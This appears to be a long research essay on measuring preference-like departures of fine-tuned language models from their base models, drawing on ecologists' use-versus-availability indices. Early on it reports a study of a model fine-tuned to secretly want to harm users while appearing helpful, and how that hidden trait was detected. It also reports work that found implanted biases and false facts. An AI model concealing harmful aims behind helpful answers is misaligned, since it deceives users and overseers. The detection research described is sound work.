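These counts can miss a large change in content. If the word that makes a story cheerful was the base model's second choice at 33 percent and fine-tuning raises it to 94 percent, the method doesn't count the position as shifted. The cheerful sentences that follow may all be what the base model would have written after that word.

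Amram used the base model to detect a hidden instruction from a model's answers. A fine-tuned Olmo model answered everyday moral questions under a hidden instruction that it secretly wanted to harm the user but should act helpfully. Amram filtered out anything suspicious, then had the base model score each answer twice, once after a description of a secretly harmful assistant and once after a neutral description. The difference between the scores, summed over 30 answers, distinguished the harmful assistant from an ordinary one with an accuracy measure of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When asked directly which instruction lay behind the answers, the fine-tuned model scored 0.36 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.48.

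The base model's probabilities linked a description of the speaker to traces too faint for the other models to identify, as the conditioning hypothesis predicts. But the hidden trait came from an instruction, and a trait from fine-tuning might leave different traces. Recognizing a speaker's text is also easier than producing it at the right rate.

A failure to reproduce a behavior by prompting is harder to interpret. In *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (2026), a Qwen-2.5 model told to act paranoid kept adding disclaimers and advice to seek help, while a version fine-tuned on paranoid answers gave such answers without these additions. But a model that adds such disclaimers has probably already had assistant training, so the comparison is weak evidence about a true base model. The prompt may also have been poor. Hubinger and colleagues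 note that fine-tuning can supply far more evidence about the speaker than fits in a prompt.

Another test is to ask the cheerful model for something in a new context, such as a letter of condolence. The letter should be sober if the model learned that the author writes cheerful fiction, but may be cheerful if it learned that the author is cheerful about everything. The fine-tuning stories fit both authors. To find out which one the base model infers, a researcher can put some of those stories in its prompt and ask for the same letter. If the fine-tuned model's letters are much more cheerful than the base model's, conditioning on the stories is a weaker explanation for their cheerfulness.

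Traits do spread in this way, to varying degrees. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that a trained trait's rate in new domains is often a linear function of its rate in the training domain, once both rates are on a suitable scale. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) cites cases in which a behavior spread to many other contexts, and others in which describing the trait in the training prompts reduced its spread. The conditioning hypothesis explains this reduction well, because a cheerful story written on request is weak evidence of its author's temperament.

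### Matching the baseline to the question

Researchers should compare a fine-tuned model with its base model on the same prompts to find out whether fine-tuning gave it a tendency. To find out whether the tendency goes beyond what the developers taught, they should compare the model with the combined training data or, after reinforcement learning, with the reward's target distribution. If the difference from the base model disappears when the base model gets a good prompt, it is best understood as a preference of the speaker the model is predicting. That preference may be the one that matters to a user who only ever talks to that speaker, but it gives no reason to suppose that the model has a separate preference of its own.

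The hardest question to answer is whether a base model has preferences of its own, because the only adequate baseline is the true conditional distribution. The best approximation is probably to count how often each continuation follows contexts similar to the prompt in fresh text from the same sources as the training data. Outsiders who can only sample from a finished assistant have to rely on tasks that specify a distribution.

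The choice of baseline matters less when several baselines agree. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message offering it one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. The message stopped just before the user announced the result, and the model had to continue it. When heads meant a dice problem and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water, the model wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Over 50 versions with different tasks, and with the sides swapped, it consistently favored the task that Anthropic had earlier found it to prefer. Its base model typically stayed near 50 percent, which is also the probability for a fair coin.

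Marks and colleagues take this result, along with internal features that appear only after fine-tuning, as a sign that the pure conditioning view is somewhat too strong, but they don't think it settles the matter. The model may have acquired the preference itself, or the assistant's traits may be carrying over into the user's lines. The model might also have learned to predict stories in which things go the way the assistant would like, which would still be conditioning, but on a kind of story rather than a kind of speaker.

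## How ecologists infer preference from use and availability

Animals can't report their preferences, so ecologists infer them by comparing what an animal eats with what grows around it. Krebs (2021), in a textbook chapter on how animals use resources, traces the simplest such measure back to 1931. In one of his examples, the grass smooth brome made up 0.3 percent of the vegetation in some bluegrass fields but 3.6 percent of the diet of the meadow voles there. The voles ate twelve times as much of it as they would have by feeding at random, which ecologists count as a preference.

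The random feeder is the baseline here, as the pure predictor is in the departure criterion. Ecologists have studied for decades how such comparisons go wrong, and most of their findings concern what counts as "available".

### Use, availability, selection and preference

In 1980 the ecologist Douglas Johnson defined four terms. *Use* is the amount of a food or habitat that an animal consumes or occupies in a fixed period. *Availability* is the amount the animal can reach, which may be less than the amount present. For example, some fruit hangs too high for a tortoise. *Selection* is the process of choosing, and use is selective when it is out of proportion to availability. *Preference* is the chance that the animal would choose something if all the alternatives were equally available.

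A biologist can measure a deer's selection by following it through a valley, but preference, as defined here, concerns what the deer would do in a situation it may never face.

Johnson also distinguished four orders of selection by scale. First, a species occupies a geographic range. Second, each animal or group settles in a home range within it. Third, the animal or group divides its time among the habitats in its home range. Fourth, it picks particular items of food at a feeding site. The result at each scale limits what is available at the next. For example, a deer that spends 90 percent of its time in meadow shows no selection within a home range that is 90 percent meadow. But if meadow covers only 10 percent of the region, the deer selected meadow strongly when it settled there.

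Field studies also differ in whether they identify individual animals. Some count droppings or tracks over a whole area. Others follow known individuals but use a single estimate of availability for all of them, and the most detailed studies measure what was available to each animal. Krebs considers data on individuals clearly more desirable, and he illustrates why with an exercise about six bighorn sheep that researchers in Wyoming tracked by radio collar. Clearcuts, patches where loggers had felled all the trees, made up 2 percent of the area. As a group, the sheep were in clearcuts at 11 percent of their recorded locations, about 5.5 times the expected share. But one sheep was there 25 percent of the time and another was never there, so a preference calculated for the group would describe neither animal.

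### The indices

The *selection ratio* is an option's share of use divided by its share of what is available. A ratio of 1 means the animal uses the option in proportion to its availability. Krebs works through a count of 117 moose tracks in a burned part of Minnesota in the winter of 1971–72. He calculates confidence intervals for the two burn habitats, and the same formula gives the intervals for the other two habitats.

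| Habitat | Share of area | Share of tracks | Selection ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interior of the burn | 34.0% | 21.4% | 0.63 | 0.35 to 0.91 |
| Edge of the burn | 10.1% | 18.8% | 1.86 | 0.97 to 2.76 |
| Forest edge | 10.4% | 25.6% | 2.47 | 1.50 to 3.44 |
| Forest | 45.5% | 34.2% | 0.75 | 0.51 to 0.99 |

A test of the whole table rules out random use fairly decisively. But the interval for the ratio at the edge of the burn just includes 1, so these tracks don't quite establish that moose use the edge more than they would by chance. Moose do favor the edge over the interior, because the difference between those two ratios is much larger than its sampling error. All these calculations treat each track as independent evidence, so they understate the uncertainty if, for example, one moose left twenty of the tracks.

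The selection ratio has a lopsided scale, with avoidance between 0 and 1 and preference from 1 to infinity. Ivlev's index instead divides the difference between the share used and the share available by their sum, giving a scale from −1 to 1 with 0 as neutral. Taking the logarithm of the selection ratio also corrects the scale, and gives the log-ratio already used for language models. *Resource Selection by the California Condor (Gymnogyps californianus) Relative to Terrestrial-Based Habitats* (2014) uses the logarithm because it is symmetric, placing ratios of one half and two equally far from neutral.

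The *Manly–Chesson index* divides each selection ratio by the sum of all the ratios, so the values add up to 1. It estimates how an animal would divide its choices if every option were equally available, which is close to Johnson's definition of preference. With three options, an animal that doesn't discriminate scores 1/3 on each.

A *resource selection function* turns the same idea into a model. It gives each kind of habitat a weight, and use is proportional to availability times that weight:

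use of i = (availability of i × weight of i) / (sum of availability × weight over all habitats).

Only the relative sizes of the weights matter, since doubling all of them changes nothing. Researchers usually make the weight an exponential function of measured features such as tree cover or distance to a road. If the coefficient for a feature is 0.69, a place with one more unit of that feature has about twice the weight, other things being equal. *Relative Selection Strength* (2017) interprets the formula to mean that an animal's use of a habitat depends both on how often it encounters that habitat and on how likely it is to select the habitat once there.

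To estimate the weights, a researcher typically marks the animal's recorded locations as 1 and a set of random locations as 0, then fits a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. In *Use and Interpretation of Logistic Regression in Habitat-Selection Studies*, Keating and Cherry complained that ecologists often misapplied the method because they misunderstood the model and the effect of the sampling design. One worry was that some random points fall in places the animal did use, and so are wrongly marked 0. The guidelines in *Conceptual and methodological advances in habitat-selection modeling* treat these criticisms as largely irrelevant because the regression is only a computational convenience. That seems right about the labels, since the random points describe what was available, including places the animal visited. But a researcher still has to decide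 which part of the map to draw the random points from.

### Dropping the forest

Suppose that forest, meadow and wetland make up 70, 20 and 10 percent of the land available to a deer, and that the deer spends 50, 40 and 10 percent of its time in them. An ecologist studying feeding habitat then excludes the forest because she decides that the deer only rests there. The remaining land is two-thirds meadow and one-third wetland, and the deer spends 80 percent of its time there in meadow and 20 percent in wetland.

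| Habitat | Available | Used | Selection ratio | Ivlev's index | Manly–Chesson index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *With forest* | | | | | |
| Forest | 70% | 50% | 0.71 | −0.17 | 0.19 |
| Meadow | 20% | 40% | 2.0 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Wetland | 10% | 10% | 1.0 | 0 | 0.27 |
| *Without forest* | | | | | |
| Meadow | 66.7% | 80% | 1.2 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| Wetland | 33.3% | 20% | 0.6 | −0.25 | 0.33 |

Leaving out the forest lowers the selection ratio for wetland from 1.0 to 0.6, so wetland goes from neutral to avoided although the deer's behavior has not changed. Meadow and wetland together made up 30 percent of the land and 50 percent of the use, so leaving out the forest multiplies both of their ratios by 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. The ratio for meadow is therefore still twice the ratio for wetland. On the logarithmic scale, each ratio falls by 0.51 and the gap between them stays at 0.69.

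The Manly–Chesson index keeps the two-to-one relation too, but its neutral value rises from 1/3 to 1/2 when the number of habitats falls from three to two, so Krebs advises against comparing its values between experiments with different numbers of options. The two measures also give different results for wetland before the forest is gone. The deer uses wetland in proportion to its area, which is neutral by the selection ratio, but wetland's Manly–Chesson score of 0.27 is below the neutral 1/3. They differ because the selection ratio compares the deer with an animal wandering at random over this landscape, which is mostly forest, whereas the Manly–Chesson index compares wetland with the average habitat, counting each habitat equally regardless of area.

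The same reversal can occur in real data. Krebs reproduces Johnson's figures for a mallard whose home range was 55 percent open water, where nobody recorded the bird. One class of wetland made up 20.1 percent of the home range and 22.1 percent of the bird's locations, so the ratio of use to availability was 1.1. If we leave out the open water, that class makes up 45 percent of what remains and the ratio drops to 0.5. Whether the mallard appears to prefer this class of wetland depends on whether the ecologist counts open water as available to it.

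Aebischer and colleagues (1993) explain why this happens so easily. An animal's shares of use must add up to 1, so avoiding one habitat almost inevitably produces an apparent preference for others. Every hour the mallard spent away from open water raised its use of another habitat. The deer example shows why statements about pairs of habitats are safer.

Johnson's own remedy was to rank the options by use and again by availability, and to take the difference between the two ranks as a measure of relative preference. With this method, Krebs notes, adding or removing an option the animal rarely uses seldom changes the order of the others. But ranks discard a lot of information. The deer uses forest most, then meadow, then wetland, and the habitats rank in the same order by area. Every difference is therefore zero, and Johnson's method would find no preference even though the deer spends twice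 the expected time in meadow.

### When availability really changes

If an ecologist leaves the forest out of the calculation, the two-to-one ratio between meadow and wetland stays the same, because the ecologist is only dividing the same observations differently. But if a fire destroys the forest, the deer might hide in the wetland reeds, and the ratio might reverse. A resource selection function with fixed weights assumes that this doesn't happen.

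In 1998 Mysterud and Ims argued that an animal's selection for a habitat often changes with the habitat's availability, especially when the animal must trade one need against another. A deer might need twelve hours a day in meadow to feed and twelve in woodland to hide, however much of each there is. The selection ratio for meadow would then be 5 where meadow covers 10 percent of the land and 1 where it covers half. An ecologist working in the second area could conclude that deer are indifferent to meadow, although they need it equally in both. Ecologists call a change in use or selection as availability changes a *functional response*.

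The ratio can also change because availability changed. *Effects of large-scale disturbance on animal space use* (2023), a study of sage-grouse after a very large wildfire, separates changes in use from changes in selection for this reason. If a fire reduces the sagebrush in a bird's home range from 60 to 30 percent, and the bird still spends 60 percent of its time there, the selection ratio rises from 1 to 2. The bird's habits are the same, so it would be odd to say that it has begun to like sagebrush.

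One response is to study how use changes across the full range of availability. *Holling meets habitat selection* (2021) does this for roe deer, using curves that the ecologist C. S. Holling devised to describe how much a predator eats as its prey becomes more common. One fitted number gives the largest share of time the deer would spend in a habitat, and another gives the habitat's attractiveness. This method needs data from many animals with different surroundings, but it can distinguish a habitat that deer want only a little of from one where they would spend all day.

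### Use without benefit

Ecologists usually measure habitat selection to learn which habitats a species needs. David Garshelis argued in a 2000 chapter that use is a poor guide to need. Johnson (2001), reviewing the book that contains the chapter, *Research Techniques in Animal Ecology*, describes the two main problems Garshelis raised as fatal flaws in assessing habitat selection. One is the assumption that the more an animal uses a habitat, the more important that habitat is to it. A desert animal that drinks for ten minutes a day spends 0.7 percent of its time at water. If waterholes cover 1 percent of its range, the selection ratio is 0.7 and the animal appears to avoid water.

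The other objection is that selection may not reflect what a habitat does for an animal's *fitness*, meaning its survival and reproduction. In 1983, Van Horne described one way this can happen. Dominant animals may hold the best ground and force the young and the weak onto poorer land, where they crowd together. If ten adults keep the good half of a valley and chase thirty juveniles into the bad half, the selection ratios are 0.5 for the good half and 1.5 for the bad.

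In an *ecological trap*, animals choose a habitat that harms them. Mayflies find water by the polarized light it reflects, and some lay their eggs on dry asphalt, which polarizes light similarly. Every egg laid there dies. An ecologist who counted the eggs would still be right to say that the mayflies preferred the road, in the sense that they were disposed to choose it.

Garshelis also discussed *demographic designs*, which compare density, survival and reproduction between habitats. Data on survival and reproduction would quickly show that the asphalt is harmful. But these designs measure benefit, and an animal can prefer what is bad for it, so they can't replace a measure of preference.

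Beyer and colleagues concluded more generally in 2010 that every estimate of preference from field data depends on how an ecologist chose to sample what was available. They argued that such an estimate does not reveal an animal's inner motivation, and that estimates made under different availability are not directly comparable. This is probably the most serious criticism for anyone who hopes to discover what an animal wants by watching it. It matters less to someone who only wants to predict where the deer will be next month in the same valley, because the availability will be much the same.

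### Feeding trials

An experimenter can control availability instead of estimating it. In a *cafeteria trial*, the animal gets several foods in equal amounts, so differences in how much of each it eats can't come from differences in supply.

Krebs gives an example in which a fish shared a large aquarium with three color types of one prey species. The experimenter replaced each prey animal the fish ate, so there were always four of each type. The fish ate 105 of the first type, 67 of the second and 28 of the third, which gives Manly–Chesson scores of 0.52, 0.34 and 0.14. Because the supply was equal, each score is that type's share of what the fish ate.

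If nobody replaces the prey, the favorite becomes scarce and the fish has to take others. The correction uses the logarithm of the fraction of each type still alive, which falls in proportion to that type's risk of being eaten if the relative risks are constant. In a second trial, the tank started with 98, 104 and 54 of the three types, and 45, 66 and 43 were left. The surviving fractions are 0.459, 0.635 and 0.796, and their logarithms are −0.78, −0.45 and −0.23. Dividing each logarithm by their sum gives scores of 0.53, 0.31 and 0.16. These agree closely with the scores from the first trial, which is some evidence that they describe the fish's behavior and not just how the experimenter stocked the tank.

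A final count can hide information about preference, as a trial with snowshoe hares shows. The hares had access to bog birch, gray-leaf willow and white spruce for 48 hours.

| Share eaten after | Birch | Willow | Spruce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| 12 hours | 45% | 25% | 5% |
| 24 hours | 90% | 55% | 10% |
| 36 hours | 100% | 75% | 15% |
| 48 hours | 100% | 85% | 20% |

The birch was gone by 36 hours, so for the last quarter of the trial the hares were choosing between willow and spruce. This makes birch and willow look almost equally popular at 48 hours. Rodgers proposed measuring the area under each food's curve over time, which gives a higher score to foods eaten earlier. The areas, scaled so that the largest is 1, are 1.00 for birch, 0.71 for willow and 0.14 for spruce.

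In a cafeteria trial, an animal that fills up on one food has less room for the rest, so the amounts it eats aren't independent measurements. *Differentiating diverse diets* calls the usual statistical analyses problematic and proposes summarizing each animal's meal by its diversity, a single number for how mixed the meal was. However, two animals with opposite tastes could have the same number.

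Equal supply also doesn't guarantee equal encounters. The fish may have eaten more of the first color because it stood out against the gravel. Under Johnson's definition, we would want to know whether the fish would still take that color if it noticed all three equally well, so the experimenter should change the gravel and run the trial again. Krebs reports that Chesson, for whom the index is named, rejected the attempt to separate preference from availability. She defined preference as any deviation from random sampling of the prey, whatever caused it, including how easily the predator found and caught each type. By her definition, the fish prefers the first color even if the gravel explains why it ate more of it.

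### Making an animal work for access

Researchers in animal welfare want to know how much an animal would lose if its cage lacked something, which a free choice doesn't measure. They therefore make access harder, for instance by making the animal push through a weighted door. An animal might visit one compartment twenty times a day and another ten times when both doors swing freely. If heavier doors reduce the visits to five and nine, the animal is more willing to work for the compartment it originally visited less often.

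In 2001 Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough published a test of this kind with farmed mink. The mink could push open weighted doors to enter seven compartments, including one with a pool of water, one with toys and an empty one. They worked hardest to reach the pool. When the researchers shut them out of it, the mink released more cortisol, a hormone associated with stress. The empty compartment was a useful control, because an animal may push open a door only to see what is behind it.

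This is better evidence about motivation than a selection ratio, because the preference persists when acting on it takes more effort and because a physiological measure agrees with the choices. The result still depends on what the experimenter offers. A mink with a river outside its cage might do very little work to reach a pool, and experimenters can't measure how much it wants something that isn't behind any of the doors.

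### Encountering options and generating them

The same calculation applies directly to language models, with the reference distribution as availability and the model's outputs as use. The sea stories make up 15 percent of outputs against an expected 5 percent, so their selection ratio is 3. Korbak and colleagues' formula for training with a KL penalty has the form of a resource selection function, with the starting model's probability as availability and exp(reward/β) as the weight.

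The problem of the missing forest also applies to language models. Suppose a base model sets 70 percent of its stories in cities, 20 percent on farms and 10 percent at sea, and fine-tuning changes these shares to 50, 40 and 10 percent. The sea is neutral because its share stays the same. If a researcher leaves out the city stories and recalculates the shares, the model appears to avoid the sea. In both analyses, the ratio of the fine-tuned share to the base share is twice as high for farms as for the sea, so a claim that fine-tuning favored farms over the sea is safer than a claim about the sea alone.

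The analogy fails on the meaning of "available". A meadow exists whether or not a deer enters it, and an ecologist can measure it from an aerial photograph. The deer's use of the meadow depends on both how often it encounters the meadow and how likely it is to select it once there. A sea story exists only if the language model generates it, so there is no separate rate of encounter to measure.

For a language model, the expected shares have to come from a baseline such as the base model. If we instead treated every token in the vocabulary as equally available, since the model can produce any of them at every step, any competent model of English would count as having an enormous preference for "the". The choice of baseline is open to dispute in a way that the area of a meadow is not.

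In another respect, the comparison is better justified for models. Random use is a convenient standard, but no ecologist expects a real animal to meet it, because nothing makes a healthy deer divide its time among habitats in proportion to their area. Prediction training does push a base model toward the frequencies in its data, so a departure from them needs an explanation in a way that a deer's extra time in meadows does not.

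Researchers can control which options are available to a model by listing two in a prompt and asking it to choose, much as an experimenter offers an animal equal amounts of birch and willow. But this measures only how the model responds to options it is given. A model that picks the sea as a topic whenever a prompt offers it might seldom write about the sea unasked.

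## Measuring a departure in a language model

The log-ratio of 1.10 for sea stories came from a single pair of percentages. To find out whether a departure is systematic, a researcher has to measure many such pairs and check that they differ in the same direction. She also has to find out whether the model favors the sea in particular or has only become more decisive in general.

### A procedure

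Suppose the researcher wants to know whether fine-tuning made a model favor certain settings for its stories. She writes 40 story requests, each in five wordings, and a list of settings such that every possible story fits exactly one. She should finalize both before she sees any output. The list has to be complete because omitting a common setting changes the log-ratios of all the others, as omitting the forest did in the deer example.

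She then needs the probability of each setting under the base model, which is the reference distribution here, and under the fine-tuned model. When a single token determines the answer, as with the prompt "My favorite season is", she can read both probabilities directly. The probability that a whole story is set at sea is a sum over every sea story the model could write, so she estimates it by sampling, say, 200 stories per request from each model. If 10 of the base model's stories and 30 of the fine-tuned model's are set at sea, the log-ratio for that request is 1.10, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.41 to 1.79.

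Both models should run at a *temperature* of 1. Temperature is a setting that raises each next-token probability to the power 1/temperature and rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature of 0.5 therefore squares the probabilities before rescaling, which creates a departure that comes from the setting rather than the model.

Next, she counts the requests with a positive log-ratio for the sea. A total over all requests can mislead, since one request about a sailor might supply the whole excess. If fine-tuning had no consistent effect, positive and negative log-ratios would be about equally common, and 30 or more of the 40 requests would have the same sign only about 0.2 percent of the time. Each request counts once, with its five wordings pooled, because rewordings of one request aren't independent evidence. She should still check that the sign is the same in each wording.

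If she tests 200 settings at the usual 5 percent threshold, about ten will pass by chance. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, suggest defaulting to the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. The threshold becomes 0.025 percent, so 30 requests out of 40 are no longer enough and she would need 32. Alternatively, she could search half of the requests for promising settings and test only those settings on the other half.

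Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) automate a search of this kind in *Diff Mining*. They run a fine-tuned model and its base model over the same ordinary web text. At each position, they list the tokens whose *logits*, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, rose most in fine-tuning. Within one context, the change in logit differs from the log-ratio by the same constant for every token, so both give the same ranking. The tokens on the most lists are the ones that fine-tuning raised across many unrelated contexts.

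One of Kocher and colleagues' models had learned false facts about baking cakes and about comments in Python code. When they sorted its raised tokens into groups, one group contained baking terms in English and Chinese, and another contained coding terms. A third consisted almost entirely of capitalized word fragments from the headings of the fine-tuning documents. Few people would say that this steady push toward capital letters means the model likes them. On models with deliberately implanted biases, a single pass found tokens related to roughly a third of the biases. A bias that doesn't raise any particular word is presumably harder to find this way.

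### Sharpening and tilt

A model can depart from its reference distribution through sharpening or a tilt. *Sharpening* makes likely outputs more likely and unlikely ones less likely without changing their order. A *tilt* favors certain content beyond what sharpening explains. Suppose the reference probabilities of a city, a farm and the sea are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Squaring these probabilities and rescaling them so they sum to 1 is sharpening. Tripling the weight of the sea and rescaling is a tilt.

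| | City | Farm | Sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| After squaring | 0.658 | 0.237 | 0.105 |
| After tripling the sea | 0.357 | 0.214 | 0.429 |
| Log of reference | −0.69 | −1.20 | −1.61 |
| Log after squaring | −0.42 | −1.44 | −2.25 |
| Log after tripling the sea | −1.03 | −1.54 | −0.85 |

Plotting the natural log of each new probability against the natural log of its reference probability separates the two cases. After squaring, the three points lie on a line with a slope of 2. After the sea's weight triples, the city and the farm lie on a line with a slope of 1, and the sea is an outlier 1.10 (the natural log of 3) above it.

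Squaring gives the city a log-ratio of 0.27, and the city's log-ratio would be positive in every context where it is the most common setting. A researcher who looked only at the log-ratios for cities would therefore find a systematic departure toward them, although the change had nothing to do with cities.

Both changes fit the exp(reward/β) formula for training with a KL penalty. With β = 1, a reward of ln 3 for sea stories triples their weight. If the reward is instead the logarithm of the model's own probability, the formula squares the probabilities. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) derives this general link between sharpening and self-reward, and *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) uses a formula that combines a power of the base probabilities with a reward for the task. In logarithms, the combined formula is

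ln(new probability) = a × ln(reference probability) + reward/β + constant,

where a is the slope of the line and reward/β is an option's height above it. So sharpening is mathematically a tilt toward whatever was already likely. It deserves its own name because its reward depends only on probability and ignores the content.

The plot needs many options to be useful. With two options, any change that widens the gap between them and keeps their order is a sharpening. For instance, the model that moved the coin from 70/30 to 90/10 raised the probabilities to a power of 2.59. With three, a line passes through any two of the points, so the researcher has to decide which point is the outlier.

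Sharpening of whole texts can also look like a tilt between categories. Suppose 60 percent of stories are sea stories, spread evenly over 60 plots, and 40 percent are farm stories, spread evenly over four. Each sea plot then has a probability of 1 percent and each farm plot 10 percent. Squaring these probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 raises the share of farm stories from 40 to 87 percent. The model would seem to have acquired a preference for farm stories, when it has only concentrated on its most likely plots.

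Chess is a convenient place to check whether real training only sharpens a model's move probabilities or also reorders them, because the legal moves are few enough to list. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on human games and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles, with a reward only if every move was right. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly amplified correct moves that the model already preferred, as sharpening would. On hard puzzles, it also brought out correct moves that had been nearly absent, which sharpening could not do because it preserves the order of the moves. It reinforced some wrong moves as well. The reward explains why training favored correct moves, so an outlier on the plot can simply be something that training rewarded.

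### What the summary statistics show

Researchers often reduce a comparison to one number. The numbers below come from the same invented example.

| Statistic | After squaring | After tripling the sea | Does it show which content the model favors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio for the sea | −0.64 | 0.76 | Yes |
| KL divergence, weighted by the new probabilities | 0.057 | 0.134 | No |
| KL divergence, weighted by the reference | 0.062 | 0.117 | No |
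| Change in entropy | −0.176 | 0.031 | No |
| Calibration gap for the likeliest setting | 0.158 | 0.229 | No |
| Excess frequency of the sea | −0.095 | 0.229 | Yes |

The KL divergences and the entropy are in *nats*, the unit for natural logarithms. A KL divergence is never negative and doesn't show the direction of a change, so a tilt toward farms could produce the same 0.134 as a tilt toward the sea. The choice of weights matters most for rare outputs. If a model stops giving an answer that has a 1 percent share of the reference, and the other answers keep their proportions, the divergence weighted by the model's probabilities is 0.01, but the one weighted by the reference is infinite. Lost variety is therefore easier to see with the reference as the weight. If a model instead produces something that the reference rules out, the divergence weighted by the model's probabilities is the infinite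 one.

*Entropy* is the average of the negative log-probabilities, and it is high when a distribution is spread out. Squaring the probabilities lowers it, but tripling the weight on the sea raises it slightly because the three settings become more nearly equal. Someone who looked for preferences only where a model's answers had narrowed would miss this tilt toward the sea.

In the example, the calibration gap is the difference between the probability the model gives its most likely setting and how often that setting is correct, taking the reference probabilities as the true frequencies. After the tilt, the model gives the sea a probability of 0.429 when the true frequency is 0.2, so it is overconfident by 0.229. After squaring, it is also overconfident, but about the city. A calibration error averaged over many questions does not show which answers caused it.

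Excess word frequency is a word's rate in the model's text minus its expected rate. Its sign shows whether the model uses the word more or less than expected, but common words can dominate the measure. If "the" rises from an expected 50,000 uses per million words to 51,000, the excess is 1,000 and the log-ratio (the natural log of the observed rate divided by the expected rate) is 0.02. If a rare word rises from 20 to 60, the excess is only 40 but the log-ratio is 1.10. Neither measure would detect a theme that the model expresses in different words each time.

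### Requests with a known correct distribution

Tests against a task distribution need only samples from the model. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked 11 models for numbers from 15 named distributions, such as the bell curve, with 1,000 separate calls for each. Ten models failed a statistical test on all 15 distributions, and the other model passed on one.

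With that many calls, even a modest departure fails the test, so the pass rate shows little about how large the departures are. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) addresses this by letting the user set how large a change to tolerate. But many of the departures Zhao and colleagues found would exceed any sensible tolerance. They also asked models to describe a person in a coat, with the coat's color drawn evenly from seven. Llama 3.3 made the coat green 96 percent of the time, a log-ratio of 1.91, while GPT-OSS-120B made it red 54 percent of the time.

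*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) happens to use the same probabilities as the invented example. Asked to choose among three options with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, GPT-4o gave the first option in 98 percent of 200 calls. This looks like extreme sharpening. In a similar test with two options, swapping their probabilities from 70/30 to 30/70 changed the model's single answer from A to B, so it was following the larger number rather than favoring A.

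Sharpening the task distribution can't explain all their results, because options with equal probabilities stay equal at any power. When the first and last of five options each had a probability of one half, GPT-4o always gave the first. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78 percent of calls, and when told not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52 percent. These results are tilts if the baseline is the task distribution, but they might still be sharpening if the baseline is a base model. For example, if a base model gave 42 three times the probability of each other number, raising its probabilities to the power 5.3 would give 42 a share of 78 percent.

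When Jang and colleagues asked the model to describe the whole distribution in one answer, the description was off by 0.03 on average, measured by total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability). Single draws were off by 0.52, even though the description showed that the model had understood the request.

A 2025 forum post, *Calibrating indifference*, proposes using such tasks in training as well as in testing. Its author, who claims no expertise, worries that human raters who have to choose between equally good answers reward a model's accidental habits. The post mentions a model trained to be positive that steered every conversation toward wedding parties. The author suggests rewarding a model for spreading its answers evenly over many draws when no answer is better than another, for example when it puts words in random order.

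A reward for evenness would reduce a model's rate of answering 42 from 78 percent to 1 percent. A KL penalty can't do this, because when every number earns the same reward, the penalized optimum is the starting distribution. The author also hopes that even answers would indicate the absence of hidden preferences, having read about an experiment in which a model's fondness for owls affected the numbers it wrote. That claim is weaker, because a model could learn to spread its numbers evenly and still favor owls in its essays. Once developers train on the test, passing it is mainly evidence that the training worked.

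Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, tried a related kind of training on 12 models. They trained on 24 families of distributions and tested on 12 others. One method taught the model the correct probability of every possible next token, and the other trained it on numbers drawn from the correct distribution. On the unseen families, both methods typically cut the error to between a half and a quarter of its earlier size. The error is the average distance the sampled numbers would have to move to match the target distribution. The improvement also held across four rewordings of the request.

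The training affected requests unrelated to mathematics. Baldelli and colleagues used 102 prompts asking for random items such as cities, animals and foods. Before training, three or four first tokens covered 90 percent of Qwen3-14B's probability, on average. After training with the first method, it took 536 tokens to cover the same share, and the proportion of distinct answers rose from 11 to 49 percent. That proportion rose in nine of the 12 models and fell in three of the smaller ones. Training on numbers seems unlikely to remove a preference for a particular city, so these results suggest that much of the original narrowness came from a general tendency to concentrate on one answer. The models could still favor some cities, though less strongly, after their answers spread out.

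The training also lowered most models' overall scores on a set of standard tests. GPT-OSS-20B's score fell from 0.46 to 0.33 under the first method, though Qwen3-14B's rose from 0.68 to 0.72. Performance dropped most clearly on arithmetic word problems, and Baldelli and colleagues suspect that training on short, direct answers discouraged the long reasoning these problems need. Most models predicted ordinary text at least as well as before, so the training had not simply flattened all their probabilities.

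### Closed models, rare events and unreliable judges

Many companies don't release the full token probabilities of their commercial models. For GPT-4o, Jang and colleagues read the log-probabilities of only the top 20 tokens, which leaves out any change in less likely tokens. Base models are often unavailable too. Jang and colleagues had matched pairs of base and fine-tuned models at around 7 or 8 billion parameters, but none for the largest models they tested. Diff Mining needs the logits of both models being compared, and in its current form both must split text into the same tokens.

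When only samples are available, a researcher can follow Rauba and colleagues and convert each answer into numbers that represent its meaning, then check whether answers from two different sources are less similar than answers from the same source. To judge whether a difference could be chance, they shuffle the answers between the sources many times and count how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the original. With 999 shuffles the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, so meeting the corrected threshold for 200 tests would require at least 3,999 shuffles. Their distance measures how much the answers differ but not how. To test for a difference in how often the sources write about the sea, a researcher could shuffle the answers in the same way but compare the share of sea stories.

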